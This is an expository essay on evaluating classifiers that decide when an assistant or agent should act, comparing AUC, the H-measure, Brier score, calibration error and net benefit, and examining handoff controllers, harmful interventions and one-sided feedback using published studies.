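Hand's main argument against AUC in *Measuring classifier performance* (2009) is that how much weight it gives each cost depends on the trigger's own scores. For example, a trigger that scores every opportunity at 0.02 has an AUC of 0.5, and all the weight in its average falls on c = 0.02, where a miss is 49 times as bad as a needless action. Trigger A's AUC averages over different costs, even though an interruption annoys the user just as much whichever trigger the developers installed.

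Hand's alternative, the H-measure, averages over the same spread of costs for every classifier. He suggested a bell-shaped distribution, Beta(2, 2), whose density 6c(1 − c) peaks where the two errors are equally bad. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, took up the choice of distribution again. It matters a great deal for triggers with low thresholds:

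| Metric | Spread of c | Weight on c below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 only | 0% |
| H-measure with Beta(2, 2) | Concentrated around 0.5 | 3% |
| Brier score | Even from 0 to 1 | 10% |
| AUC of trigger A | Trigger A's scores | 98% |

With Hand's default, the H-measure thus weights costs the same way for every trigger, but it gives almost no weight to the costs that matter for a safety filter. It also assumes the best threshold for each c, so like AUC it can't distinguish trigger B from trigger A.

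### The defence of AUC

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri replied to Hand in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* and developed the reply in their 2012 paper. They accept his mathematics but point out that he assumes the best threshold is used for each cost ratio. Other ways of setting thresholds lead to AUC without weights that depend on the classifier.

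Suppose the system acts on the highest-scoring share of opportunities, and that share is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. If the two errors are equally bad on average, the expected cost is the expected error rate, which is

½ + π(1 − π)(1 − 2 × AUC).

The scores matter here only through AUC, so comparisons between classifiers are consistent. At a low base rate, however, the scenario is odd, because a system that acts on a random share of opportunities is wrong about half the time however it ranks them. Trigger A would have an expected error rate of 48.6%, compared with 48.0% for a perfect ranking and 50% for a random one.

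The second route sets the share of opportunities acted on equal to the miss's share of the two costs. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers tested on the same data. A naive Bayes model had the better AUC (0.791 against 0.671), and a decision tree had the better Brier score (0.231 against 0.328). These are their expected costs when all cost ratios are equally likely:

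| How the system sets its threshold | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Equal to c | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| By the share of cases to act on | 0.188 | 0.248 |

The model with the worse Brier score has the lowest cost of all. It ranks cases well but gives poor probabilities, so it does well when the system uses only the ranking. Which model is better therefore depends on how the threshold will be set.

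The rule works well in their example because, judging by the figures, the classes are about equally common, but it fails when few cases call for action. If a miss is nine times as bad as a needless action, the system acts on 90% of opportunities under this rule. With trigger A, it takes 8,805 needless actions and misses about 5 cases. Counting each miss as nine needless actions, the total is 8,850 instead of 940.

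Hernández-Orallo and colleagues attribute the belief that AUC is fundamentally flawed to a widespread misreading of Hand. Hand and Anagnostopoulos probably encouraged that belief by calling AUC "fundamentally incoherent", although they mean only that the weights change with the classifier. Hand's objection holds for a trigger whose threshold comes from the costs of errors. The defence of AUC applies to systems that can take only a set number of actions, where the ranking alone decides which cases get one.

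### The dispute over the Brier score

The Brier score uses the same weights for every trigger, so Hand's objection doesn't apply to it. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) demonstrates a different problem, using an example from cancer surgery. Before operating, a surgeon wants to know whether the cancer has spread to nearby lymph nodes, which happens in 20% of patients. Removing the nodes is fairly harmless, while leaving cancer in them leads to a recurrence. It is therefore reasonable to remove them when the predicted probability of spread is above 5%, which treats a miss as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary removal.

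One test is specific. It correctly clears 95% of patients without spread but finds only half of those with it. The other is sensitive, with the two figures reversed:

| | Specific test | Sensitive test |
|---|---|---|
| Misses per 1,000 patients | 100 | 10 |
| Unnecessary removals per 1,000 patients | 40 | 400 |
| Brier score, results read as 0 or 1 | 0.1400 | 0.4100 |
| Brier score, results read as calibrated risks | 0.1169 | 0.1386 |
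| Net benefit at 5% | 0.0979 | 0.1689 |

The specific test has the better Brier score either way, even though it causes over three times the harm (equivalent to 1,940 unnecessary removals, against 590 for the other test). When results are read as 0 or 1, the Brier score is the error rate, which favors the specific test because most patients have no spread.

Removing everyone's lymph nodes has a net benefit of 0.1579, also better than the specific test, but a very poor Brier score of 0.8. Assel and colleagues found the same conflict between the metrics when they compared two miscalibrated models. The model that overestimated risk had the worse Brier score (0.1708 against 0.1540) but the higher net benefit at a 5% threshold (0.1583 against 0.1483). The reverse problem occurs when the disease is common and treatment is very harmful.

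The specific test does badly in this comparison partly because surgeons leave the nodes in after a negative result. A patient with a negative result still has a 100 in 860 chance of spread, or about 12%, well above the 5% threshold. A surgeon who knew this would remove the nodes whatever the result, so the test would be useless rather than harmful, with a net benefit of 0.1579. The sensitive test would still have a higher net benefit. The example therefore shows that choosing by Brier score can lead to the wrong test when the threshold is known, but misreading negative results is what lowers the specific test's net benefit from 0.1579 to 0.0979.

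### Averaging only over plausible thresholds

Flores and colleagues agree that averaging over every threshold is the source of the trouble. Their remedy is to average over a range from a to b that experts consider plausible. Before calculating squared errors, the evaluator moves any score below a up to a, and any score above b down to b. Write s′ for the result, and y′ for the outcome moved in the same way, so that 0 becomes a and 1 becomes b. With the missing factor of one half restored, the formula is

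**average cost = [1 / (2(b − a))] × mean of [(y − s′)² − (y − y′)²].**

With a = 0 and b = 1, this is half the ordinary Brier score. When Flores and colleagues recreated the lymph node example with a range of 5% to 20%, the sensitive test scored 0.12 and the specific one 0.18 (both values are twice the average cost), so the better test now has the better score. The rest of their table needs some caution, because the model labelled "well calibrated" has a worse Brier score than one that ranks cases the same way but supposedly underestimates risk. That shouldn't happen with a million simulated cases. The "well calibrated" model's score of 0.17 also doesn't match the 0.1386 that Assel and colleagues calculated.

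In the running example, thresholds from 0.05 to 0.2 give an average cost per opportunity of 0.0094 for trigger A, 0.0175 for never acting and 0.120 for trigger B. If trigger A scored its top group at 0.95 instead of 0.53, its ordinary Brier score would get worse, but its restricted score would stay the same, because the system acts on that group at every threshold in the range. The restricted score's insensitivity to this error is a strength if the range is right, but if the costs later change and the threshold moves to 0.7, the error will have gone unnoticed.

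Which option scores best can depend on the range of thresholds chosen. Treating everyone beats the specific test at a threshold of 5%, but its net benefit falls to 0 at 20%, and its average over the whole range is slightly lower than the test's. Flores and colleagues also show a reversal on real breast cancer data. Doctors disagree about the level of risk at which to recommend the preventive drug tamoxifen to a woman, with proposals from 1.66% to 3%. Of four models, one adjusted for a 2% threshold had the worst ordinary Brier score (0.0415, against 0.0263 for each of the others) but the best score within that range of thresholds.

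*Weighted Brier Score* (2024) replaces the range with a smooth distribution of costs that peaks at a value experts choose. Flores and colleagues object that experts would also have to specify the spread around the peak, which is harder than naming the lowest and highest thresholds they would accept. A third option is to average net benefit over the range. This gives slightly more weight to high thresholds than averaging the cost does, because net benefit at threshold c equals the base rate minus cost/(1 − c). Between 5% and 20%, 1 − c falls only from 0.95 to 0.80, so the two averages will usually agree.

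### Matching the metric to the decision

Flores and colleagues sort metrics by whether each decision is made independently or a fixed number of actions must be shared out, and by whether the threshold or budget is known when the classifier is tested.

| | Each decision stands alone | Fixed number of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold or budget uncertain | Brier score, log loss (ideally over a plausible range) | AUC, area under the precision-recall curve |
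| Threshold or budget known | Net benefit; accuracy if both errors are equally bad | Precision or recall among the top K cases |

The bottom-right entry does not depend on the costs. If a team will investigate exactly K alerts, replacing a false positive with a true positive saves c by avoiding a needless action and 1 − c by avoiding a miss, for a total of 1. The trigger that finds the most positive cases among its top K therefore has the lowest total cost at any cost ratio.

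AUC suits an uncertain budget only if every budget is equally likely, including one large enough to act on every case. A team that can handle between 50 and 100 alerts a day would learn more from the precision of the K highest-scoring cases each day, averaged over K from 50 to 100.

Most published evaluations use something else. Flores and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, read 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024: ICML on machine learning, FAccT on fairness and accountability, and CHIL on health. Among papers with binary classifiers, these shares reported each metric:

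| | ICML | FAccT | CHIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55.8% | 61.3% | 33.6% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 8.7% | 2.9% | 27.7% |

AUC appeared in 78.8% of the CHIL papers, and proper scoring rules such as the Brier score in fewer than 15%. Flores and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly choose metrics suited to decisions with a known threshold or a shared budget, whereas most real decisions are independent and have uncertain costs. The counts are probably about right, since they matched the results from a stronger model and a few manual checks. The claim about real decisions is less certain because it rests partly on the stronger model's reading of each paper. Flores and colleagues left that reading out of their summary because it required more complex reasoning.

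### A verdict on 32 measures

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2025) judged 32 measures by two criteria in *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, the journal version of the medical guidance that uses ADNEX as its example. A measure should be proper, meaning that no wrong set of probabilities can score better on average than the true ones. It should also either describe statistical performance alone or account correctly for the costs of errors. Seventeen measures met both criteria, fourteen met one, and only the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, met neither.

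Every measure based on yes-or-no classifications, including accuracy, is improper unless the threshold is 0.5 or the base rate. Suppose 100 opportunities each have a true probability of 0.3 of needing action. At a threshold of 0.1, a miss counts as nine times as bad as a needless action, so 30 misses are worse than 70 needless actions and the system should act on all 100. But accuracy counts both errors equally, and acting produces 70 errors while staying silent produces 30. A trigger that wrongly scored the group at 0.05 would therefore have higher accuracy than one that correctly scored it at 0.3.

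The same thing happened with ADNEX after recalibration. Every strictly proper measure improved, but nearly all the summary measures of classification, such as accuracy and F1, got markedly worse. Correcting ADNEX's underestimates put more women above the 10% threshold. This was right given the costs, but it also produced more false positives.

Van Calster and colleagues recommend that every evaluation report four things:

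- AUC
- a calibration plot
- net benefit with a decision curve, or another measure of clinical utility
- a plot of the predicted probabilities, separately for cases with and without the event.

The guidance leaves the Brier score off its list, although the score is strictly proper. It describes the score as less informative than separate measures of ranking and calibration, but useful for comparing models on the same data. Vickers, who helped to invent decision curves, is an author of both this guidance and the critique by Assel and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent support for net benefit. The argument for net benefit doesn't depend on how many papers support it, because at a known threshold it is total cost in different units.

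The fourth item is easy to overlook, but it is especially helpful when few cases call for action. For trigger A, it would show 53% of positive cases at a score of 0.53, 25% at 0.05 and 22% at 0.005. The shares of negative cases at the same scores would be 1%, 10% and 89%. A developer could then see that any threshold above 0.05 would catch at most 53% of the moments when the user needs help.

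## When the need for action is predicted well but acting does not help

Net benefit gives full credit for every true positive, as if acting on a positive case always solved the problem. But an assistant can correctly detect that its user is stuck and still offer a useless suggestion. A monitoring system can correctly predict that an AI agent will fail at a task that nobody else could finish either. AUC, ECE and the Brier score measure how well a classifier predicts a label such as "help is needed" or "the task will fail", but the decision to act depends on how much acting would improve the outcome.

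### The benefit of acting

The benefit of acting is the expected utility of acting minus the expected utility of not acting, with all costs included. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, write it for a situation h as

**τ(h) = Q_act(h) − Q_continue(h).**

If these are the only two options, the system should act when τ is positive.

The cost rule from the first section is a special case. Keep its costs, C_FP for a needless action and C_FN for a miss, but suppose that acting on a positive case solves the problem only with probability s. If it fails, the user has both the interruption and the unsolved problem, at a cost of C_FP + C_FN. Acting is then at least as good as silence when

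(1 − p) × C_FP + p(1 − s) × (C_FP + C_FN) ≤ p × C_FN,

which simplifies to

**p × s ≥ c,**

where c is the threshold from the original rule. It now applies to the probability that help is both needed and effective, which is simply p if s is 1.

Trigger A scores 200 opportunities at 0.53, and the threshold is 0.1. Suppose that in half of them the user is writing a formula, where the assistant's suggestions solve 80% of problems, and in the other half the user is fixing a printer, where they solve 10%. Then p × s is 0.42 for formulas and 0.05 for printers, so the system should offer help only with formulas. Compared with silence, offering help does as much good as avoiding 324 needless actions in the formula half, and as much harm as adding 47 in the printer half. Trigger A is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold on its score can separate the two halves.

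Zhang and colleagues give a similar example with two tasks that an agent has a 0.82 risk of failing. Handing the task to a stronger model can rescue only one of them. Suppose that a success is worth 1, a failure −1 and quitting 0, and that a handoff costs 0.05. With invented success rates for the stronger model, the expected utilities are:

| Stronger model's success rate | Continue | Hand off | Quit | Best action |
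|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | −0.64 | 0.85 | 0 | Hand off |
| 10% | −0.64 | −0.85 | 0 | Quit |

A system with a threshold of 0.82 or lower hands off both tasks, and one with a higher threshold hands off neither.

### When a threshold on need is enough

Tang and colleagues give the condition under which a fixed threshold on the probability of need is sure to be optimal. The benefit of acting must rise with that probability, and the other features of the action, such as the quality of the suggestion, must be either fixed or averaged over correctly.

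If s is the same at every opportunity, the condition holds and the threshold on p is c / s, so an assistant whose help works half the time should use a threshold of 0.2 instead of 0.1. When s varies, using its average works less well. Suggestions solve 45% of problems in trigger A's top group on average, so p × s is 0.24 and the best policy based on the score alone is to act on all 200 opportunities. This saves the equivalent of 277 needless actions, compared with 324 for a system that can distinguish formula problems from printer problems.

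The condition fails if the cases most likely to need help are also the hardest to fix. If help works 80% of the time at p = 0.3 but only 5% at p = 0.9, then p × s is 0.24 in the first case and 0.045 in the second. With c = 0.1, the system should act at p = 0.3 but not at p = 0.9.

### Trying every action from the same point

Ordinary logs contain only the outcome of the action that the system took. Zhang and colleagues avoided this limit by using simulated environments that they could replay. Their main tests use ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, with agents built on two small language models. The procedure has four steps:

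1. Let the agent attempt a task and record every step.
2. Pick a point in the attempt and replay the recorded actions up to it, checking that each step matches the original.
3. From that point, try each option separately: let the agent continue, hand the task to an expert program, or quit.
4. Record the utility of each option. Success counts 1 and failure −1, minus 0.05 for a handoff and 0.01 for each further step. Quitting counts 0.

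Zhang and colleagues used these outcomes to train a controller that chooses an action based on information available at that point, such as the type of task and the number of steps so far. In use, the controller chooses one action without trying the others. They judged each method by its regret, the average gap between the utility of its chosen action and that of the best action at the same point.

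The trigger that predicted failure had an AUC of 0.74 and a calibration error of 0.06, but acting on its thresholds gave a regret of 0.506, compared with 0.110 for the controller. Even when the thresholds were chosen using the test results, the regret was 0.275. Where the failure score was above 0.7, the best action was to hand off in 46% of cases and to quit in 48%, and the two kinds of case were mixed together across that range of scores.

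To test whether the label was responsible, they kept the input features, the type of model and the method of choosing thresholds the same, and changed only what the model learned to predict:

| Prediction target | Regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent will fail | 0.513 |
| Utility of continuing | 0.451 |
| Benefit of handing off over continuing | 0.152 |
| Whether the expert would succeed | 0.124 |
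| Utility of handing off | 0.094 |

Predicting the agent's and the expert's utilities separately, then comparing them with a decision rule, lowered regret to 0.069. It was also the only approach that still beat the failure label when the expert stopped after two or three steps. Predicting only the benefit of handing off did worse because the system can also quit. If both the agent and the expert would fail, the difference between their utilities is close to zero, which doesn't show that quitting is better than either.

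Recalibration could not reduce regret because it applied an increasing function, which kept the scores in the same order, and Zhang and colleagues chose new thresholds after each recalibration. In a separate analysis of pooled data from all runs, Platt scaling cut the calibration error of the agent's stated confidence from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318. For the failure score, calibration error fell from 0.060 to 0.047 and regret stayed at 0.358. A team that sets its threshold from costs and keeps it fixed can still make much better decisions after recalibrating.

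### Handing tasks to a real model

The expert in these tests was the simulator's own planning program. Zhang and colleagues then ran 300 new ALFWorld tasks with GPT-5.4 as the stronger model, and let the system decide after every step:

| Policy | Handoffs | Success | Mean utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent always continues | 0% | 24% | −0.72 |
| Always hand off | 100% | 40% | −0.39 |
| Act on predicted failure | 48% | 37% | −0.15 |
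| Quit at the first decision | 0% | 0% | −0.01 |
| Controller trained on outcomes | 35% | 45% | 0.02 |

The controller succeeded more often than the failure trigger and used fewer handoffs. But its utility was only 0.03 higher than that of quitting every task immediately, and the paper gives no interval for this difference. The controller quit in 28% of episodes and the failure trigger in 27%, but not necessarily on the same tasks, so the experiment can't separate the effect of better handoffs from that of better decisions to quit.

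Gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks. Regret fell from 0.423 to 0.394 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 0.436 to 0.417 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. The interval for the HotpotQA difference includes zero. The only intervention used there was having the same model answer again with a tool, and this may be too weak for better timing to matter.

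Zhang and colleagues also simulated an intervention that always gives the right answer on these benchmarks. Its value is 0.9 after the penalty for using it, while the value of continuing with a failure probability of p is 1 − 1.5p. Intervening is therefore best whenever p exceeds 1/15, so the system can decide using only a threshold on failure probability. Predicting benefit should help most where an intervention works in some high-risk cases but not others, as in ALFWorld.

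### Interventions that break a working run

A needless intervention in an agent's work can turn a success into a failure, whereas a needless offer of help usually just distracts a person briefly. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict whether an agent would fail. Its AUC was 0.94 on new tasks. When the predicted probability of failure exceeded 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On HotpotQA, this lowered the success rate of agents running on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to between 35% and 39%. The success rate of agents running on GLM-4.7 fell by at most four percentage points.

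Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails without intervention, r the share of those failures that become successes with it, and d the share of successes that become failures. Then

**change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d,**

which is positive when p > d / (r + d). Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating the three numbers in a pilot of about 50 tasks before deployment. In their ALFWorld pilot, the agent failed 89% of tasks, r was 12% and d was 56%. The failure rate has to exceed 0.56 / 0.68 = 82%, so intervening should help slightly, by about 4.5 points. In the full test of 202 tasks, one variant raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%. A pilot this small gives only a rough estimate of d, since 50 tasks with an 11% success rate contain just five or six successes.

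For agents running on Qwen3-8B, which solved 57% of HotpotQA tasks alone, intervening lowered the success rate at every threshold from 0.4 to 0.9. At a threshold of 0.6, the rate was 51%, compared with 49% when the system intervened equally often at random. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even perfect prediction of failure would add only 4 to 8 points across the three models. Nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps of tasks that the agent was about to complete.

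### Hard tasks and unlucky runs

A trigger can also reach a high AUC by predicting the failures that an intervention can't fix. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) gives an example with coding agents in which half of the software problems are easy and half are hard. An agent has a 90% chance of solving an easy problem and a 10% chance of solving a hard one, and nothing else affects the outcome of a run.

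A trigger that flags every hard problem predicts failure with an AUC of 0.90. If the system restarts all flagged runs, the overall success rate stays at 50%, because each new run on a hard problem has the same 10% chance of success. The trigger misses the failures on easy problems, where a second attempt would succeed 90% of the time.

Real predictors have a similar weakness. Shi and Assunção used 3,492 runs by seven language models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. A score based only on how many other models had failed at a problem reached an AUC of 0.92, while predictors that read the agent's actions reached about 0.62. Among runs on the same problem, these predictors reached 0.60, and a score based only on which model was running reached 0.72.

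The predictors had therefore learned almost nothing about whether a particular run had gone wrong, which determines whether a restart will help. They were fairly simple text classifiers tested with one agent framework, so better classifiers may detect this better. Shi and Assunção recommend judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure.

### Why many systems predict need anyway

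Estimating benefit requires data on outcomes both with and without the action, ideally from a randomized trial, while estimating need requires only records from before the action was available. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, compared the two approaches on five randomized trials, including trials of job training, smaller school classes and grants to poor families in India.

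In a simulation, the model was given part of the outcomes in advance so that its estimates of benefit would be accurate. Choosing people by estimated benefit then did substantially better than choosing those at highest risk. But the real data from most of the trials were not good enough to estimate benefit that accurately, so predicting risk can be a reasonable fallback.

Whether it works to choose people by predicted risk depends on how closely risk and benefit are related. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a study of services for unemployed people in which the predicted length of unemployment was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. The paper also notes that there can be moral reasons to help those in greatest need first, even if others would gain more.

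### Need and acceptance as separate estimates

Nobody can rewind a real user's afternoon to try a different action, but an assistant can record whether the user accepts its offers. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, use such responses in an assistant that estimates two probabilities: p_need, that the user needs help, and p_accept, that the user would accept an offer. A rejected offer costs C_FA. Silence costs C_FN if the user needed help and would have accepted it. The expected costs are

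offering: (1 − p_accept) × C_FA

silence: p_accept × p_need × C_FN,

so the assistant should make an offer when

**p_accept ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + p_need × C_FN).**

The required chance of acceptance falls as the probability of need, p_need, rises. If a miss is twice as bad as a rejected offer, the threshold is 0.83 when p_need is 0.1 and 0.36 when p_need is 0.9.

This formula follows from the costs, but the paper's appendix gives a different one for the code, with p_need × C_FN in the numerator. With the same costs, the second formula gives a threshold of 0.17 when p_need is 0.1 and 0.64 when it is 0.9, so the assistant interrupts most readily when help is least needed. The error probably comes from an inverted fraction in the appendix's derivation. According to a footnote, all reported results use the second formula, so they may not test the correct rule.

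On 233 recordings of user activity, 62.5% of the assistant's offers were false alarms when it used only its estimate of whether the user would accept help, 29.1% when it used only its estimate of whether the user needed help, and 22.9% when it used both estimates after calibration. (The 62.5% doesn't match the reported precision of 46.2%, which would imply that 53.8% of offers were false alarms.) Three language models voted on the labels, and an offer counted as correct only if the user both needed it and would accept it. This definition favors using both estimates.

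Multiplying the two probabilities also treats need and acceptance as independent in any given situation. If users who need help are more likely to accept it, the formula understates the harm done when the system stays silent. A user can also accept a suggestion that turns out to waste time, so acceptance does not always mean the user benefited.

### What a silent system never learns

A system that learns from users' responses gets feedback only when it acts, which is called one-sided feedback. If it offers help, the user accepts or refuses, but if it stays silent, it never finds out whether the user wanted help. Grant and Leslie (2021), in *Apple Tasting Revisited*, describe the classic version from the 1990s, in which a worker at a packing plant can find out whether an apple is bad only by tasting it, but tasting a good apple makes it unsellable. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*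 (2026) gives the example of bail, where a court can observe whether defendants reoffend before trial only if it releases them. The paper calls training only on the observed cases a naive solution.

Suppose trigger A runs with a threshold of 0.1 and its developers evaluate it on users' responses. They see 200 opportunities, 106 of them positive, but the other 94 positive cases are missing from their data. Recall appears to be 100% instead of 53%, and the base rate appears to be 53% instead of 2%. AUC is 0.5 because all 200 opportunities have the same score.

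Retraining on such data corrects only scores that are too high. The system makes an offer, the user refuses, and the score comes down. When a score is too low, the system makes no offer, so it never receives the evidence that would raise the score. Tang and colleagues add that rewarding a system for accepted offers favors moments when people accept easily, and can overlook other people who would have benefited.

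The standard remedy is to act on a random sample of the opportunities at which the system would have stayed silent. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) uses an algorithm of this kind to train a classifier that receives feedback on its mistakes only when it gives one of its two answers. If developers record the probability of acting at each opportunity, they can weight each sampled case by the inverse of that probability, so a case sampled at 1% counts as 100 cases. Without any randomness, developers can't learn from even a very large log what the untried actions would have achieved.

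Most random offers are unnecessary when few cases call for action. Sampling 1% of trigger A's 9,800 silent opportunities would add 98 offers a week and find about one positive case. Sampling 10% of its middle group would add 100 offers and find about five, but would miss all 44 positive cases in the lowest group. Asking users afterwards about a sample of silent moments is less intrusive, but it measures need, not benefit. Randomized offers can measure both, because developers can compare similar moments with and without an offer. Tang and colleagues suggest such trials where they are ethical and safe.

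### When acting changes the outcome

Acting can also change the outcome that the trigger predicts. Suppose 82% of the tasks scored at 0.82 would fail without a handoff. If handoffs rescue half of those failures, only 41% of the tasks fail, and the score looks badly calibrated because the handoffs worked. If the system instead quits every task with a high failure score, all of those tasks fail, including some that the agent would have completed, and the trigger looks more accurate.

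*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves that, in medicine, decisions based on a model can harm patients even while the model's predictions still separate good outcomes from bad ones. It also proves that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for decisions, because it has changed nothing. These results do not apply to a label such as "the user wanted help", which is the same whether or not the system made an offer. If acting can change the label, developers have to test the trigger's forecasts on cases in which the system did not act, chosen at random.

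## Reading AUC, ECE and the Brier score side by side

AUC, ECE and the Brier score can together reveal faults that none of them shows alone, provided the reader also knows the base rate. These are some common combinations:

| Pattern | Example | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| High AUC, high ECE | Trigger B: 0.861 and 0.246 | The ranking is useful but the probabilities are wrong, often because of rebalanced training data, a changed base rate or, as in Auto-MD-bench, ranks submitted as probabilities. |
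| AUC of 0.5, ECE of 0 | Always predicts 0.02 | The trigger knows the base rate and nothing else. |
| Low Brier score, skill score of 0 or less | Always predicts 0: 0.0200 and −0.02 | Positive cases are rare, so any constant close to 0 gets a low Brier score. |
| Brier score equal to ECE | Always predicts 0: 0.02 and 0.02 | The trigger probably gives only scores of 0 and 1, in which case both metrics equal its error rate. |
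| High AUC, ECE of 0, low precision | Trigger A with a threshold of 0.05: precision 0.13 | Nothing is wrong with the probabilities. Few opportunities call for action, and the costs determine whether acting is still worthwhile. |

A negative skill score leaves open whether the trigger is useless or only miscalibrated, and ECE can sometimes settle this. Perfect recalibration would lower the Brier score by the average squared gap between score and frequency. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so the improvement is at least ECE². The recalibrated Brier score is therefore at most

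**Brier score − ECE².**

If this limit is below π(1 − π), the Brier score for always predicting the base rate, the trigger would have positive skill after recalibration. If the limit is higher, the trigger could still have positive skill after recalibration. For example, trigger B's limit is 0.035, well above the reference of 0.0196, yet recalibration would lower its Brier score to 0.0141. On a small test set, noise tends to raise ECE, which makes the calculated limit too low.

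### Nine triggers for one desktop assistant

Liu and colleagues report all three metrics for nine triggers, which makes their study a good one to practise on. Its data come from a benchmark that Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Proactive Agent*. The training set has 6,790 events, which language models generated by simulating users at work. The test set has 233 events from 12 scenarios, based on recordings of real activity.

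Lu and colleagues had language models write suggestions for each event, and three people judged five of the suggestions. An event counted as calling for help if the annotators accepted at least one. The label therefore depends partly on how good the suggestions were, and a user may have needed help that none of the models suggested.

The nine triggers differ in how they represent the user's activity:

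- A lookup table returns how often events with the same verb, such as "opened" or "searched", called for help in the training data.
- Logistic regression and boosted trees use 65 hand-made features, including the application in use and the time since the previous event.
- Two small neural networks read the last five events through a text encoder, which is frozen in one version and fine-tuned in the other.
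- Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B, two language models, answer whether to act, and the score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no".
- Another copy of Qwen3-0.6B tries to write a suggestion. The score is 1 if it writes one and 0 if it leaves the field empty.
- A graph model, the trigger that Liu and colleagues propose, connects each event to the files, applications and websites involved and to the events before it.

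The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's Brier scores and ECEs and a base rate of 34%; the paper does not report them. Always predicting 34% would give a Brier score of 0.34 × 0.66 = 0.224.

| Trigger | AUC (help required) | Brier score | ECE | Skill score | Limit after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb lookup | 0.585 | 0.319 | 0.294 | −0.42 | 0.233 |
| Logistic regression | 0.580 | 0.270 | 0.201 | −0.20 | 0.230 |
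| Boosted trees | 0.636 | 0.309 | 0.267 | −0.38 | 0.238 |
| Text network, frozen encoder | 0.574 | 0.601 | 0.611 | −1.68 | 0.228 |
| Text network, tuned encoder | 0.621 | 0.593 | 0.599 | −1.64 | 0.234 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, yes or no | 0.668 | 0.584 | 0.596 | −1.60 | 0.229 |
| Qwen3-8B, yes or no | 0.644 | 0.580 | 0.592 | −1.58 | 0.230 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, writes suggestions | 0.505 | 0.657 | 0.657 | −1.93 | 0.225 |
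| Graph model | 0.738 | 0.308 | 0.334 | −0.37 | 0.196 |

All nine skill scores are negative. As probabilities, every trigger's scores are worse than predicting 34% for every event.

ECE alone would lead to a poor choice of trigger. It ranks logistic regression first and the graph model fourth, behind even the verb lookup, which uses only an event's verb. But only the graph model has a limit below 0.224 in the last column, which shows that it has skill once recalibrated. The other triggers may too, but the published numbers aren't enough to establish it.

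The Qwen3-0.6B model that writes suggestions has a Brier score equal to its ECE, as expected from a trigger that outputs only 0 or 1. Its 66% error rate matches that of a system that acts at every event, and its AUC of 0.505 is no better than chance.

### One table, two labels

The AUC of 0.738 and the Brier score of 0.308 are computed from the same predictions but against different labels. For the AUC, an event is positive if it requires an offer of help, and about 24% of events do. The Brier score and ECE use another label, under which about 34% are positive. On that label, the graph model's AUC is 0.703.

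Liu and colleagues also report AUC under two broader definitions. It is 0.658 when every event at which silence would be unacceptable counts as positive, and 0.639 when every event at which some offer would be tolerable does. The same scores therefore have four different AUCs, and only 0.703 should be read alongside the Brier score. The graph model leads under all three definitions that the paper uses to compare the triggers, though the choice of definition affects how good it looks.

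### What temperature scaling achieved

In a separate analysis, Liu and colleagues applied temperature scaling to the graph model. The last row shows what a constant score of 0.5 would achieve on the same label:

| Scores | Brier score | Skill score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph model, original | 0.310 | −0.38 | 0.336 |
| Graph model, after temperature scaling | 0.259 | −0.15 | 0.227 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.250 | −0.11 | 0.16 |

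Temperature scaling cut ECE by about a third but didn't change any decisions at the 0.5 threshold, because it can't move a score across 0.5. The skill score stayed negative. A constant score of 0.5 would have done better on both ECE and the skill score, although it contains no information about any event.

The method was poorly suited to the fault. The graph model's scores lie mostly between 0.55 and 0.85, while only 34% of events are positive. If the scores are too high throughout, their average is the positive rate plus the ECE, 0.34 + 0.336, or about 0.68. Calibrating them would then mean moving many below 0.5.

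Differences in the base rate probably explain part of the excess. Positive cases make up 88% of the training set, but 55% and 34% of two other parts of the study's data. To compensate, the developers gave each positive training case a weight of only 0.15. This lowers the effective share of positive cases in training to 52%, still well above 34%. The simulated training events may also differ from real ones in other ways, so correcting the odds for the base rate alone might not be enough.

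Platt scaling could shift all the scores down. If a constant shift in log-odds is the right correction, it divides the odds by about four, so a score of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of roughly 0.2. By the cost rule, a threshold of 0.5 on the uncorrected scores treats a missed chance to help as about four times as bad as a needless offer. Nobody chose that trade-off, though it may be sensible for an assistant.

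### A stable threshold is not calibration

One version of the paper calls the graph model's probabilities well calibrated, partly because its best threshold varied little across the language models that write the suggestions. Liu and colleagues paired each trigger with 14 of these language models and found the threshold that would have worked best for each pair on the test set. The standard deviation of these thresholds was 0.035 for the graph model and ranged from 0.086 to 0.396 for the other triggers.

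A small spread in the best thresholds is convenient because one threshold then works for every language model. However, the spread doesn't indicate whether a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance. Adding 0.2 to every score would raise every best threshold by 0.2 and leave the spread unchanged.

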